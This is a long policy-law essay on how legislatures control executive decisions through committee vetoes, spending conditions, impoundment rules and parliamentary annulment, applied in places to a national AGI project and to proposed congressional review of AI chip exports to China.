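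The House Appropriations Committee replied that it would repeal both its veto and NASA's authority to exceed the ceilings. NASA would then need an act of Congress each time a program had to exceed its ceiling. This would have satisfied *Chadha*, but NASA did not want it. Its administrator, James Beggs, wrote to the committees on August 9 that fixed ceilings could seriously harm research programs, in which unforeseen technical problems are normal.

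Beggs suggested moving the ceilings out of the law and into the conference report, the document in which negotiators from the two houses explain a bill. In return, he promised that NASA would not exceed them without the committees' prior approval. The promise was not legally binding, but NASA was still keeping it when Fisher wrote nine years later. Fisher suggests that NASA did so because the committees could have put the ceilings back into law if it had stopped.

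The White House budget office was less careful. In 1987 its director, James Miller, objected to a clause that required the administration to get written approval from the Appropriations Committees before moving foreign aid money between accounts. The House committee again threatened to repeal both the approval requirement and the authority to move money. David Obey, who chaired the subcommittee responsible, told the administration to "spend the money like we appropriated it". Miller backed down, and Congress enacted the usual clause. When he objected again the next year, Congress deleted both the requirement and the authority.

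The two sides settled in 1989. The new law required the administration only to follow the "regular notification procedures" of the committees, which then had fifteen days to object. The administration could legally go ahead over an objection, but it would probably have lost the authority again the following year. Congress got much the same control from a notice requirement as from a veto, mainly because it had just shown that it would withdraw the authority.

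Committees have also obtained consent rights over foreign policy. In 1989 Secretary of State James Baker wanted $50 million in humanitarian aid for the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. To get it, he agreed that aid would stop after November 30 unless he received letters from party leaders and the relevant committees in both houses. The White House counsel objected. Robert Bork, a former federal judge, called the deal "even more objectionable" than the veto in *Chadha*, because mere committees could now stop the money. Four members of Congress sued, but a federal court dismissed the case, holding that they had no standing and that the elected branches should resolve the dispute.

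### What presidents say and what courts allow

Presidents have regularly objected to committee vetoes in signing statements, the written comments they issue when signing bills. George H. W. Bush signed the 1992 spending law, which included the clause on redecorating offices, but announced that he would treat its committee vetoes "as having no legal force or effect". This amounted to treating them as Carter had, as requirements to report and wait. Agencies often kept asking the committees for approval anyway.

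A court that struck out the need for approval might not leave the agency free to move the money, though these statements assume it would. Under *Alaska Airlines*, the court would ask whether Congress would have given the agency this flexibility without the veto, and the disputes over NASA and foreign aid suggest that Congress often would not have. In 1988 Congress removed the veto and the flexibility together. An agency that won its case against the veto might therefore lose the power to move money, which is another reason not to sue.

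Agencies may lawfully defer to committees. The leading case, *City of Alexandria v. United States* (1984), concerned the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings. The GSA had to notify committees before it negotiated the sale of surplus property worth more than $10,000, and its own regulations allowed the sale after 35 days if no committee had commented adversely. A lower court thought this amounted to a committee veto. The federal appeals court reversed, finding "nothing unconstitutional" in an agency choosing to respect an objection, and added that the separation of powers makes such cooperation more necessary than in a parliamentary system.

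The ruling protects an agency that gives way to a committee, but it does not help the committee if the agency ignores its objection. Under *Chadha* the committee's refusal has no legal force, and an informal promise like Beggs's creates no legal duty. A committee can have great influence over an agency for years without gaining any right that a court would enforce.

One kind of committee veto has avoided this problem by applying only inside Congress. After Dwight Eisenhower objected to committee control of executive decisions, Congress barred appropriations for certain real estate projects until its public works committees had approved them. Eisenhower accepted this because it governed how Congress appropriated money, and Richard Nixon agreed in 1972 that it was constitutional. Such a rule can block a project's funding only before Congress appropriates the money.

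### When the threat stops working

Bagenstos argues that the arrangement depends on Congress watching how agencies spend and being willing to punish them, and that it began to break down under Donald Trump. In 2019, after Congress appropriated only $1.375 billion for a border wall, Trump directed about $6.7 billion to it from other sources, and his second administration went much further.

A budget cut is a weak threat against officials who want a program to shrink. Congress won the dispute with Miller because the administration wanted to use its aid money flexibly. On January 20, 2025, by contrast, Trump ordered a pause in foreign development aid, and a week later the budget office told agencies to pause grants across the government. An analysis by a group of former aid officials, reported by ProPublica, found that foreign aid spending was still much slower than in recent years, though the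 State Department disputes this.

The White House also took more control over decisions that agencies had worked out with their committees. Russell Vought, the budget director, said the appropriations process should be "less bipartisan". According to Bagenstos, the administration removed, sidelined or overrode officials who would have imposed internal checks on its spending.

He says the appropriators largely accepted this, hoping the administration would obey the next full-year spending laws if the wording were a little more specific. For 2025 Congress had extended the previous year's funding along with its conditions, so an agency that ignored a committee could keep the flexibility it already had. The clearest cases that year of committees refusing consent were the holds on arms sales, which the administration overrode.

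Congress tightened some of its laws for 2026. Education Week (2026) reports that the new education budget restricts moving money between programs much more explicitly than before, and that there are some signs the administration might interfere less. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, found that the new safeguards mostly apply to particular agencies and that their effect was still unclear.

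A national AGI project would probably need large sums every year, so its managers would have good reason to consult the committees while building the system. Secrecy need not prevent this, since the Pentagon's rules already provided for approval by the Intelligence Committees. Deployment is harder to control this way, because a President might need to defy the committees only once, and might value deploying an AGI more than anything they could take from him in the next budget.

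A dispute over the FBI's headquarters shows how much the wording of a clause can still matter. Congress had told the GSA to choose one of three sites in Maryland and Virginia, and in 2023 the GSA chose Greenbelt, Maryland. On July 1, 2025, the GSA and the FBI announced that the FBI would move to the Ronald Reagan Building in Washington instead. CBS News' *Judge blocks plan to move FBI headquarters to Reagan Building* notes that Trump had objected to moving the headquarters to Maryland, which he called a "liberal state".

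*Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), filed by the Maryland Attorney General's Office, describes how the FBI and the GSA treated the appropriations committees differently. The FBI notified the committees that it was redirecting $555 million, citing a law that required 15 days' notice before it reprogrammed money, but did not ask for their consent. In September the GSA asked the committees to approve a transfer of about $844 million and promised not to commit the money until they did. Maryland challenged the FBI's decision in court but not the GSA's request, because the GSA had said it would wait.

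The GSA may have been more cautious because moving money between accounts needs statutory authority, so going ahead without the committees' approval was legally riskier. But an administration with little respect for Congress's control of spending was still asking two committees for permission on a project the President cared about.

In January 2026 Congress provided by law that certain funds the FBI had redirected "may not be further obligated" until the FBI sent both committees a completed architectural and engineering plan. The law did not require the committees' approval, a condition that would have been invalid. When Judge Theodore Chuang blocked the move in August, he noted that the FBI had submitted no such plan, according to Government Executive (2026). He added that nothing in the 2026 spending package approved a headquarters at the Reagan Building.

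## Using appropriations to control single decisions

The clause that froze the FBI's money is an appropriations condition, a provision in a spending law that forbids or limits the use of money for a stated purpose. Such conditions are the nearest lawful substitute for the legislative veto. The Constitution forbids taking money from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law, and most appropriations for running the government last a year. A President who wants to continue a project therefore needs a new law, just as when a power expires, and either house can refuse to pass it.

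To stop a single project, Congress usually adds a condition to a spending bill that the President needs for other reasons, rather than refuse the whole bill. The President must then accept or veto the bill as a whole. In June 1973 Congress passed a spending bill that would have ended the bombing of Cambodia at once. Richard Nixon vetoed it, and the House failed to override the veto. But the fiscal year was about to end and agencies needed money, so Nixon accepted a compromise that cut off funds on August 15, and the bombing stopped that day.

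The timing helped Congress, because if it had already funded the bombing for another year, Nixon could have vetoed any cutoff without risking funding for the rest of the government. Congress faces this pressure too. If a house insists on a condition and the President refuses it, that house may have to let agencies shut down.

### Which conditions satisfy Chadha

Clauses that limit spending or authority differ mainly in who can lift the limit:

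| Clause | How it works | Who can lift the limit | Valid under *Chadha*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prohibition | No money may go to the stated purpose | Congress, by a new law | Yes |
| Condition the executive must meet | Money is unavailable until an agency reports, waits or certifies a fact | The executive, by meeting the condition | Yes |
| Release by later law | Money is unavailable until Congress enacts a joint resolution | Congress, by a new law | Yes |
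| Sunset clause | A power ends on a set date | Congress, by a new law | Yes |
| Release by committee | Money is unavailable until named committees consent | The committees | No |

With the first four methods, Congress acts only by passing laws, either the original statute or a later one. A committee that releases money changes what officials may do without Congress passing a law, which *Chadha* forbids. Under *Bowsher v. Synar*, Congress cannot give the decision to the Comptroller General either.

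A clause that withholds funds until a later law releases them is the strongest of these for controlling a single decision. It is an approval procedure applied to money, so either house can block the funds by not passing that law. A clause that releases the funds once the executive meets a condition is weaker, especially if the President's own appointee certifies that the project has met it.

The Congressional Research Service explains that a sunset clause ends a power regardless of how the executive has used it, so an agency that wants to keep the power has a reason to cooperate. Congress does not have to review any particular decision. The clause also limits the risk that a later development, such as a new technology, will let the executive use an old power in ways Congress never intended. But Congress must find time to renew the powers it wants to continue.

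An expiry date does not undo what the executive did before it, and Congress can weaken its effect by continuing to fund the program. Congress often funds programs whose authorization has lapsed, and the appropriation is usually sufficient authority to continue them. A drafter who wants the lapse to stop a project would also have to ban spending on it after that date.

Other parts of the Constitution limit these clauses. In 1943 Congress barred salary payments to three named officials it considered subversive. The Supreme Court struck the clause down three years later because it punished individuals without a trial.

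### Money for the Contras

The Boland Amendments, named after Representative Edward Boland, limited American support for the Contras in Nicaragua during the 1980s. The December 1982 version barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua". The Reagan administration said the purpose of its aid was to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador, and the aid continued.

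In October 1984 Congress wrote a much broader ban. It barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other "agency or entity" involved in intelligence activities from spending that had the effect of supporting the Contras' military operations, whatever the purpose. The law allowed $14 million for the Contras after February 1985, but only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. In April the Senate voted for the money, but the House voted against it, 248 to 180. The money was not released, so one house had lawfully stopped a specific policy that the President wanted.

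The war continued anyway. Staff of the National Security Council, led by Oliver North, kept the Contras supplied with money from Saudi Arabia, private donors and secret arms sales to Iran. A lawyer for a White House intelligence board advised in 1985 that the ban did not cover the council's staff. The congressional committees that investigated the affair disagreed, but Congress had already voted to resume military aid by the time the affair became public in late 1986. The ban was fairly effective at controlling the money Congress had appropriated, but it did not end the operation.

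### Guantanamo and the ban on dealings with China

Congress has also used spending laws to control who leaves the military prison at Guantanamo Bay. Since 2011 it has barred the Pentagon from using its money to bring detainees to the United States. Barack Obama objected repeatedly but brought no detainees to the country after the ban, and the prison was still open when he left office. *Countering Other Adversaries*, a House Armed Services Committee summary of the defense act for 2026, shows that Congress extended its bans on closing the prison and on releasing detainees to Afghanistan or any state sponsor of terrorism.

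In 2014 a spending condition failed to stop the Pentagon from sending detainees to another country without the required notice. The Pentagon's spending law allowed such transfers only "in accordance with" a section of the annual defense act, which required 30 days' notice to eight committees. On May 31 the Pentagon sent five detainees to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier whom the Taliban had held for almost five years. Its letters to the committees were dated the same day and arrived two days later. The GAO's *Department of Defense* (2014) put the cost of the transfer at $988,400, paid from the Army's operating budget.

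The Pentagon defended the transfer on two main grounds. It argued first that the spending law banned only unlawful transfers, and that this one was lawful even without notice because the Secretary of Defense had made the required findings about security. The GAO replied that this would make the notice requirement meaningless, since the spending law referred to the whole section and did not rank its parts. The GAO clearly had the better reading of the text.

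The Pentagon also argued that the requirement was unconstitutional in this case because a month's notice would have interfered with the President's duty to protect Americans abroad and members of the armed forces. The GAO declined to rule on this argument. Obama had warned when he signed the defense act that the section might violate the separation of powers in some circumstances. According to The Week's *GAO*, the Pentagon said it had a "fleeting opportunity" to save the soldier and that the Justice Department had approved the swap.

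Executive lawyers used a similar constitutional argument against a 2011 ban on bilateral dealings with China. The ban, promoted by Representative Frank Wolf, applied to NASA and the White House science office unless a later law specifically authorized the activity. The science office took part in talks with Chinese officials that May. The Justice Department concluded that Congress could not use the ban to stop the President's representatives from conducting diplomacy. The GAO found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks.

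NASA, by contrast, generally obeyed. A joint space program with China would have needed years of large appropriations. Later versions of the clause allowed some contacts if NASA certified that they posed no security risk and notified Congress beforehand.

These cases suggest that spending conditions work best on expensive, slow and visible projects. The prisoner exchange and the science talks cost little and were over before Congress could respond. The final order to deploy an AGI could cost just as little.

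### Ways around a condition

Executive lawyers can sometimes get around a condition by reading it narrowly, without arguing that it is unconstitutional. If Congress bans spending for a particular purpose, as it did in 1982, the executive can claim a different purpose. If the ban lists the agencies it covers, the executive can use one that is not listed. Some narrow readings are sound, and in 1976 the GAO itself concluded that bans on "combat activity" in South Vietnam and Cambodia had not prevented the military from rescuing Americans there.

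The executive can also look for money the condition does not cover. The Guantanamo clause covered funds "appropriated or otherwise made available in this Act", so by itself it did not restrict money from other laws. Broader clauses refer to "this or any other Act". If Congress appropriates little for a project but does not forbid spending other funds on it, the executive may also be able to use its authority to transfer money to make up the difference. Trump got much of his border wall money this way in 2019.

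Unspent balances weaken the control Congress gets from annual appropriations, because an agency with money left from earlier years does not need a new appropriation immediately. When appropriations lapsed in October 2025, the Pentagon paid troops with research and testing funds left from the previous year. It also accepted $130 million from a private donor toward their pay. In July 2025 Congress had given the Pentagon roughly $150 billion that would remain available until September 2029, long enough to support a project through several annual budgets.

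A ban on federal spending may not stop a project that uses private or foreign money. Unless a statute lets the agency keep gifts, an official who receives money for the government must normally deposit it in the Treasury, and spending it then requires an appropriation. North's network kept its money outside the Treasury. A national AGI project that used a private developer might not need to hide anything, since the company could pay for a training run itself. A spending ban would then stop the work only if it also covered the officials, facilities and government computers that the project used.

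### The Antideficiency Act

The main penalty for spending against a condition comes from the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits officials from obligating, or legally committing, more money than Congress has made available. The GAO reasons that if Congress forbids a use, the amount available for it is zero, so any spending on it violates the act. Obligating money without giving a required notice can also violate the act. The GAO found that the Secret Service did this when it obligated $5.1 million in reprogrammed funds before its department told the appropriations committees, although the law required 15 days' notice for amounts above $5 million.

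An official who violates the act can be suspended without pay or dismissed. A knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine, but nobody appears ever to have been convicted of one. These penalties probably deter career staff who approve payments more than they deter a President or his close advisers.

The act is weak because the executive enforces it against itself. The head of the agency must report a violation to the President and Congress, and may deny that one occurred. The GAO can publish its disagreement but cannot punish anyone. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and in the Bergdahl case it had already approved the transfer. Nobody was convicted of breaking the Boland ban either. The Iran-Contra convictions were for offenses such as obstructing Congress and making false statements.

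Courts offer limited help. Bagenstos notes that appropriations law is often exempt from judicial review, and a forbidden payment may not injure anyone in a way that lets them sue. When a Guantanamo detainee challenged the transfer limits as unconstitutional, a federal court dismissed the claim for lack of standing without deciding whether the limits were valid.

*The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (Cassidy and Swick, 2026) argues that Congress cannot legally enforce its requirements against a disobedient executive and must rely on appropriations, oversight and even impeachment. It reports that the Trump administration has disputed or refused to follow limits in the 2026 defense act. The claim that Congress has no legal means of enforcement is slightly too strong, because Congress can authorize either house or the GAO to sue, though a house would still have to show standing.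 The executive may also carry out its decision before the lawsuit ends.

### When the President refuses to spend

The reverse problem arises when the President withholds money that Congress wants spent. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a President who asks Congress to rescind, or cancel, an appropriation can withhold the money for 45 days. The President must then release it unless Congress has passed a law canceling the appropriation. In a "pocket rescission", the President sends the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are over.

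The GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* (2018) concluded that when the president proposes to rescind money, he must release it early enough for agencies to use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) describes the White House budget office's reply. The statute expressly stops a temporary deferral from running into the next fiscal year but sets no such limit on proposed rescissions, so the budget office infers that Congress chose to let the president withhold that money past the end of the year.

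That is a fair inference from the wording, but it would let a President cancel spending without a new law. The GAO compares this with the line-item veto, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1998 because it let the President repeal parts of statutes by himself. The rule that stopped the House from acting alone in *Chadha* should also apply to the President.

On August 28, 2025, Trump proposed canceling nearly $5 billion in foreign aid that would expire at the end of September. A lower court ordered the administration to spend the money, but on September 26 the Supreme Court suspended that order for $4 billion of the aid in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025), and the funds lapsed. The majority concluded preliminarily that the 1974 act barred the aid groups' lawsuit, but did not decide whether pocket rescissions were legal.

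Justice Kagan, dissenting with Sotomayor and Jackson, cited a clause saying that the act does not affect "the claims or defenses of any party to litigation concerning any impoundment". She added that the government itself had told the appeals court a month earlier that private groups could sue to enforce appropriations laws.

If private groups cannot sue, enforcement falls to the Comptroller General, who must wait 25 days before going to court. On September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended and with the House away until after the elections, Trump proposed canceling more than $800 million from 11 accounts. The GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* again concluded that he could not withhold the money past its expiry. *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking 2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune expected the courts to have the final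 word. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* reports that by October 7 a lawsuit was under way and no court had upheld the tactic on the merits.

A pocket rescission makes bargains over spending less reliable, though it cannot give a President money for a project that Congress has refused to fund. Congress might agree to fund a national AGI project only if the same law paid for independent safety testing, and the President could then spend the project money and let the testing money expire. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require the President to release withheld funds in time for agencies to use them, shorten the Comptroller General's wait before suing, or state clearly that private parties may sue. Democrats are trying to tighten the wording of the next appropriations bills.

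## Approval and annulment of executive decisions in parliaments

Congress relies on spending conditions largely because it cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. But in Britain, Australia, Germany and the European Union, a single legislative body can lawfully block certain executive decisions, and no president can veto the result. British and European legislators rarely use these powers, in Britain mainly because the government usually controls the chamber that would have to vote against it.

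### Annulment and approval in Britain

British ministers issue much of the country's detailed law as statutory instruments, which are regulations and orders made under powers in an Act of Parliament. Most set general rules, but some concern a single matter. Two from the parliamentary session that began in November 2023 dealt with an Abu Dhabi-backed fund's proposed purchase of the Telegraph newspaper. The Act that grants the power also specifies how Parliament reviews its use. The counts below come from *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* (England, 2024) and cover November 2023 to May 2024.

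| Procedure | When the instrument takes effect | What Parliament can do | Instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made negative | Once the minister has signed it | Either house can annul it, usually within 40 days | 270 |
| Draft affirmative | Only after the House of Commons and usually the House of Lords approve it | Either house whose approval it needs can refuse | 136 |
| Made affirmative | Usually once the minister has signed it | It lapses unless the Commons and usually the Lords approve it, typically within 28 or 40 days | 7 |

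The negative procedure is a one-house veto of the kind Congress used to write into statutes. If either house votes to annul an instrument within 40 days, the government must revoke it. The 40 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or between sessions, or when both houses are adjourned for more than four days.

Members of the Commons seldom get that vote, because the government controls most of the chamber's time. Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, examined the 2019–21 session, when ministers laid more than 800 made negative instruments before Parliament. Members tabled motions against 13 of them. Eight of the 13 got a debate, three in the session's final week. Five of the eight debates came after the 40 days had run out, when it was unclear whether a vote would still bind the government. Keir Starmer, then leader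 of the opposition, tabled motions against 11 instruments and got no debate on four. The Commons has annulled six negative instruments since 1946, most recently in 1979.

The affirmative procedure at least forces ministers to arrange a vote. But in the 2023–24 session, committees of 16 to 18 members debated 154 instruments, while the full Commons debated only six. The parties' managers effectively choose the members of these committees. A debate lasts at most 90 minutes, and the full House then votes without further discussion. Blackwell, in *Delegated Legislation*, counted 11 instruments of any kind that the Commons rejected from 1950 to late 2015. Neither house can amend most instruments, so a member who objects to one part has to reject the whole instrument.

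Ministers used the made affirmative procedure much more during the pandemic. The Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard* shows that they used it for 118 of the 582 coronavirus instruments laid by March 3, 2022. A restriction could bind the public for weeks before members voted on it. Voting afterward is reasonable for a rule that Parliament can later lift, but much less useful for a decision that nobody can reverse.

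### The tax credits vote of 2015

The government has no assured majority in the unelected House of Lords and does not control its timetable. The Commons can eventually override the Lords on most bills but not on statutory instruments, so the Lords has a stronger veto over a minister's regulations than over an Act of Parliament.

In 2015 the Conservative government proposed cutting about £4 billion from tax credits, which are payments to people on low incomes and families with children. It used a draft affirmative instrument under a 2002 law that required both houses to approve such changes. The Hansard Society's *Licence to kill* points out that ministers could have chosen a route that excluded the Lords.

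On October 26 the Lords voted 310 to 99 against rejecting the cuts outright. They then voted 307 to 277 for an amendment that declined to consider the cuts until the government had responded to an independent analysis and considered ways to soften their effects. The UK Parliament's *Tax Credits (Income Thresholds and Determination of Rates) (Amendment) Regulations 2015* (2015) records the amendment. The government dropped the cuts the following month.

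It also asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative leader of the Lords, to review the chamber's powers. Strathclyde (2015) wrote in the *Strathclyde Review* that the convention on statutory instruments had been "fraying for some years". But while the review was still under way, Blackwell pointed out that the convention had collapsed in 1999 and that Strathclyde himself had declared it dead. Blackwell also argued that removing the veto would strengthen the government rather than the Commons. The Commons' record supports this, since it rarely rejects statutory instruments.

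The Lords kept its veto but has used it cautiously. From December 2018 to January 2026, members tabled 16 motions to stop draft instruments, according to the UK Parliament's *Motion to stop the instrument becoming law tabled (House of Lords)*. One of these, against regulations on interference with national infrastructure, lost by 295 votes to 62 in February 2026 (Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026)). In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Instruments (Amendment) Bill [HL]*, one member said that Labour had not supported any such motion while in opposition after 2015, even on Brexit legislation. The threat to the chamber's powers may have discouraged Labour from using them.

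### Australia's reversed default

Australian law prevents a government from saving an instrument by leaving an objection off the schedule. Guidance from the Parliament of Australia describes the standard procedure:

1. After the government tables an instrument, any senator or member of the House of Representatives has 15 sitting days to give notice of a motion to disallow all or part of it.
2. The chamber then has another 15 sitting days to deal with the motion.
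3. If the chamber passes the motion, the instrument ceases to have effect. If the chamber rejects the motion or its sponsor withdraws it, the instrument stands.
4. If the motion is still unresolved when the time runs out, the law treats the instrument as disallowed.

This default is unusual because the effect of inaction depends on whether anyone has objected. Under Britain's negative procedure, an instrument survives if the house does nothing, and under the draft affirmative procedure it fails. In Australia, an instrument survives without a vote if nobody challenges it, but once a single member does, the government must win a vote to keep it. This gives Parliament much of the control of an approval procedure without making it vote on thousands of routine measures.

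A government with a majority can still defeat the motion. Senators give most of the notices, probably because governments often lack a majority in the Senate. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Delegated legislation and disallowance*, senators also inserted the power to move disallowance into a general law of 1904, after earlier customs and excise laws had included it despite ministers' resistance.

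Parliament has also exempted many instruments from disallowance, some in the Acts that authorize them and others through a general list of exemptions. The report *Bypassing democracy* argues that in doing so Parliament has given up part of its role in holding ministers to account.

### Armed deployments in Germany

The German government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the country's elected chamber, before each armed deployment of its forces abroad under the Parliamentary Participation Act (*Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2005). Its request must describe the mission, area, maximum number of soldiers, expected duration and cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and can later withdraw its consent.

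The law's simplified procedure for minor deployments resembles Australia's. The Bundestag is presumed to consent unless a parliamentary group or 5 percent of its members demand a debate within seven days.

The German government may deploy forces without the Bundestag's prior consent when danger is imminent, or to rescue people whose lives public debate would endanger. In an emergency, it must immediately ask the Bundestag to approve a deployment that is still under way, and withdraw the forces if the Bundestag asks. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015* (2015) confirmed these duties in a case about a 2011 evacuation from Libya. But the court held that the government need not seek approval afterward if the mission has already ended. A short operation can therefore take place without any vote, much as the Bergdahl exchange was over before Congress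 could respond.

German courts can check whether the government needed parliament's consent. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008), this depends on whether there was a concrete expectation that soldiers would become involved in armed conflict, and the court reserved full power to review that question. A parliamentary group had brought the case over surveillance flights above Turkey in 2003, and won. For American arms sales, by contrast, courts do not review the President's claim of an emergency, and members of Congress usually lack standing to sue over lost votes.

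The Bundestag may be unlikely to refuse consent even when the government needs it, because a chancellor normally has a majority there and can threaten to resign if that majority deserts him. In November 2001 Gerhard Schröder combined a vote on joining the war in Afghanistan with a vote of confidence in his government, so members of his coalition who opposed the deployment had to decide whether to bring down their own government over it. He got two votes more than he needed.

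### Objections in the European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can adopt "delegated acts" that supplement or amend less important parts of EU laws. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the directly elected European Parliament had no veto over such measures until 2006. LSE's *A dearth of legislative vetoes* (2016) traces the introduction of the veto to criticism that the EU was undemocratic. The Lisbon Treaty strengthened the veto in 2009 by letting EU laws allow either institution to object on any grounds.

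The EU's AI Act lets either the European Parliament or the Council block the Commission's delegated acts. According to the European Commission's *Article 97*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a delegated act takes effect only if neither institution objects within three months. Either can extend this period by another three months, and the act can take effect early if both say they will not object. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts at any time, though acts already in force remain valid. The power lasts five years and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

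One use of this power is to decide which AI models face the strictest rules. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The Commission must change this threshold when technological progress requires it, and Parliament or the Council can block the change.

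Neither can use this veto to make the Commission act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, though experts and EU governments had urged it to.

*Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking* (2017) found that formal vetoes were very rare from December 2009 to April 2017 and did not increase significantly after the Lisbon Treaty made them easier. To object, the European Parliament needs a majority of all its members and the Council needs a qualified majority, so absences and abstentions favor the Commission. The Commission must also consult experts from every member state before it adopts an act, which probably resolves some objections early. The number of vetoes does not measure how often the Commission changed a proposal to avoid one.

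### Why these vetoes are lawful

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so Parliament can attach any condition to a minister's powers, including annulment by one house. Bills need the monarch's assent, which is a formality, but votes on instruments do not. In the EU, the treaty authorizes objections to delegated acts. In Germany, the Constitutional Court derived the need for the Bundestag's consent from the constitution's provisions on defense.

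Australia is the most interesting comparison, because its written constitution also requires a bill to pass both houses and receive assent, but Australians accept disallowance by one house as a limit on the power Parliament has delegated. Justice White made essentially the same argument in his *Chadha* dissent. The Australian practice shows that a constitution with such requirements for passing laws need not forbid one-house vetoes. It is weaker evidence about the American Constitution, since Australian ministers sit in Parliament and depend on its support, while the President is separate from Congress.

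That dependence also explains why the vetoes are weak. Members of a governing party rarely want to defeat their own leaders, and a majority that has turned against a government can replace it. A parliamentary majority can also change the law without a presidential veto. The vetoes matter most in chambers the government does not control, such as the Lords in 2015. American voters elect the President and each house separately, so one-house vetoes would probably restrain a President more often than they restrain a prime minister, at least when an opposing party controls the House or Senate.

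### What Congress could copy

| Parliamentary rule | Valid in a US statute? | Nearest valid version |
|---|---|---|
| One chamber annuls a decision (Britain, EU) | No | Disapproval by joint resolution |
| A decision has no effect until the legislature approves it (Britain, Germany) | Yes, if approval takes a joint resolution | Approval procedure |
| A decision takes effect at once but lapses without approval (Britain) | Yes, if approval takes a joint resolution | Temporary power with a fixed expiry date |
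| One member's objection makes inaction fatal (Australia) | Almost certainly not | Expiry in every case, or after an event Congress does not control |
| One chamber ends a deployment or a delegation (Germany, EU) | No | Fixed expiry date |

Britain's made affirmative procedure would be the easiest to adapt for emergencies. A statute could let the President act immediately for 30 days, but his authority would then end unless Congress enacted a joint resolution extending it. As with other expiry dates, either house could end the authority by declining to pass the resolution.

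The Australian rule is harder to copy, because a single member's notice would change what the executive may lawfully do. That would be even harder to defend under *Chadha* than a one-house veto, because it takes fewer people. Congress could instead let an event outside its control trigger the requirement for approval, much as a losing bidder's protest pauses a government contract. For example, if an independent executive inspector reported a specified danger, the President's authority to continue could expire unless Congress renewed it. However, the President might then try to appoint an inspector who would never report such a danger.

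## Bills to give Congress a vote on AI chip exports

Two bills from 2025 on exports of advanced chips to China are the first serious attempts to apply an approval or disapproval procedure to AI. Companies train AI models on large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and need more of them to run the finished models. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the best ones. China cannot make nearly enough of its own, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks this shortage is the main thing stopping China from overtaking the United States in AI.

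*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes how American policy on chip exports to China changed. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both tried to keep advanced chips from China. In April 2025 the second Trump administration announced a ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the existing limits, but it reversed the ban a few months later. In December it said it would also allow sales of the much more powerful Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X.

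In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that it would consider each license application for these chips on its merits, instead of presuming that it would deny them. The rule capped shipments at half of each chip's American sales. Khawam notes that this still allowed China nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to produce that year. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to develop its own. The Treasury would also collect a 25 percent tariff.

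### Two bills with opposite defaults

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced the *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* in August 2025, after the reversal on the H20. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.) The bill would bar the export of any advanced AI chip to China unless the Secretary of Commerce approved the export and Congress then enacted a joint resolution approving it.

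The No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025 had five cosponsors, all Democrats. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists no action on the bill after its introduction.

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) on December 18, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) presents it as a response to the administration's move to license H200 exports. Mast chose a disapproval procedure modeled on the one for arms sales. His committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025), justifies this by saying that "technologies that shift military power require congressional oversight".

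The original bill covered exports to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It would have canceled existing licenses and frozen new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy on chip exports. After that, Commerce could approve a license only by this procedure:

1. It sends the application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, stating how many chips the buyer would get and on what conditions.
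2. It certifies that it can verify and enforce safeguards against military, intelligence or surveillance use, that American buyers will not go short of chips, and that the sale will not reduce the American lead in computing power.
3. It waits 30 days. If Congress enacts a joint resolution against the export in that time, Commerce may not issue the license.

Unlike the arms sales law, the bill has no minimum value for notifying Congress, so an administration could not avoid review by splitting a large order into small ones. Neither this bill nor Krishnamoorthi's has an emergency waiver, but Krishnamoorthi's exempts exports for humanitarian purposes "as determined by the Secretary of Commerce". That is a loophole, because the official whose decisions Congress wants to check would decide whether the exemption applied.

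By the time the House committee voted in January, Mast's bill also required Commerce to refuse every export license for chips above the H200's level, such as Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. The ban extended to less powerful data center chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 if they exceeded certain performance thresholds. This was meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip like the H20.

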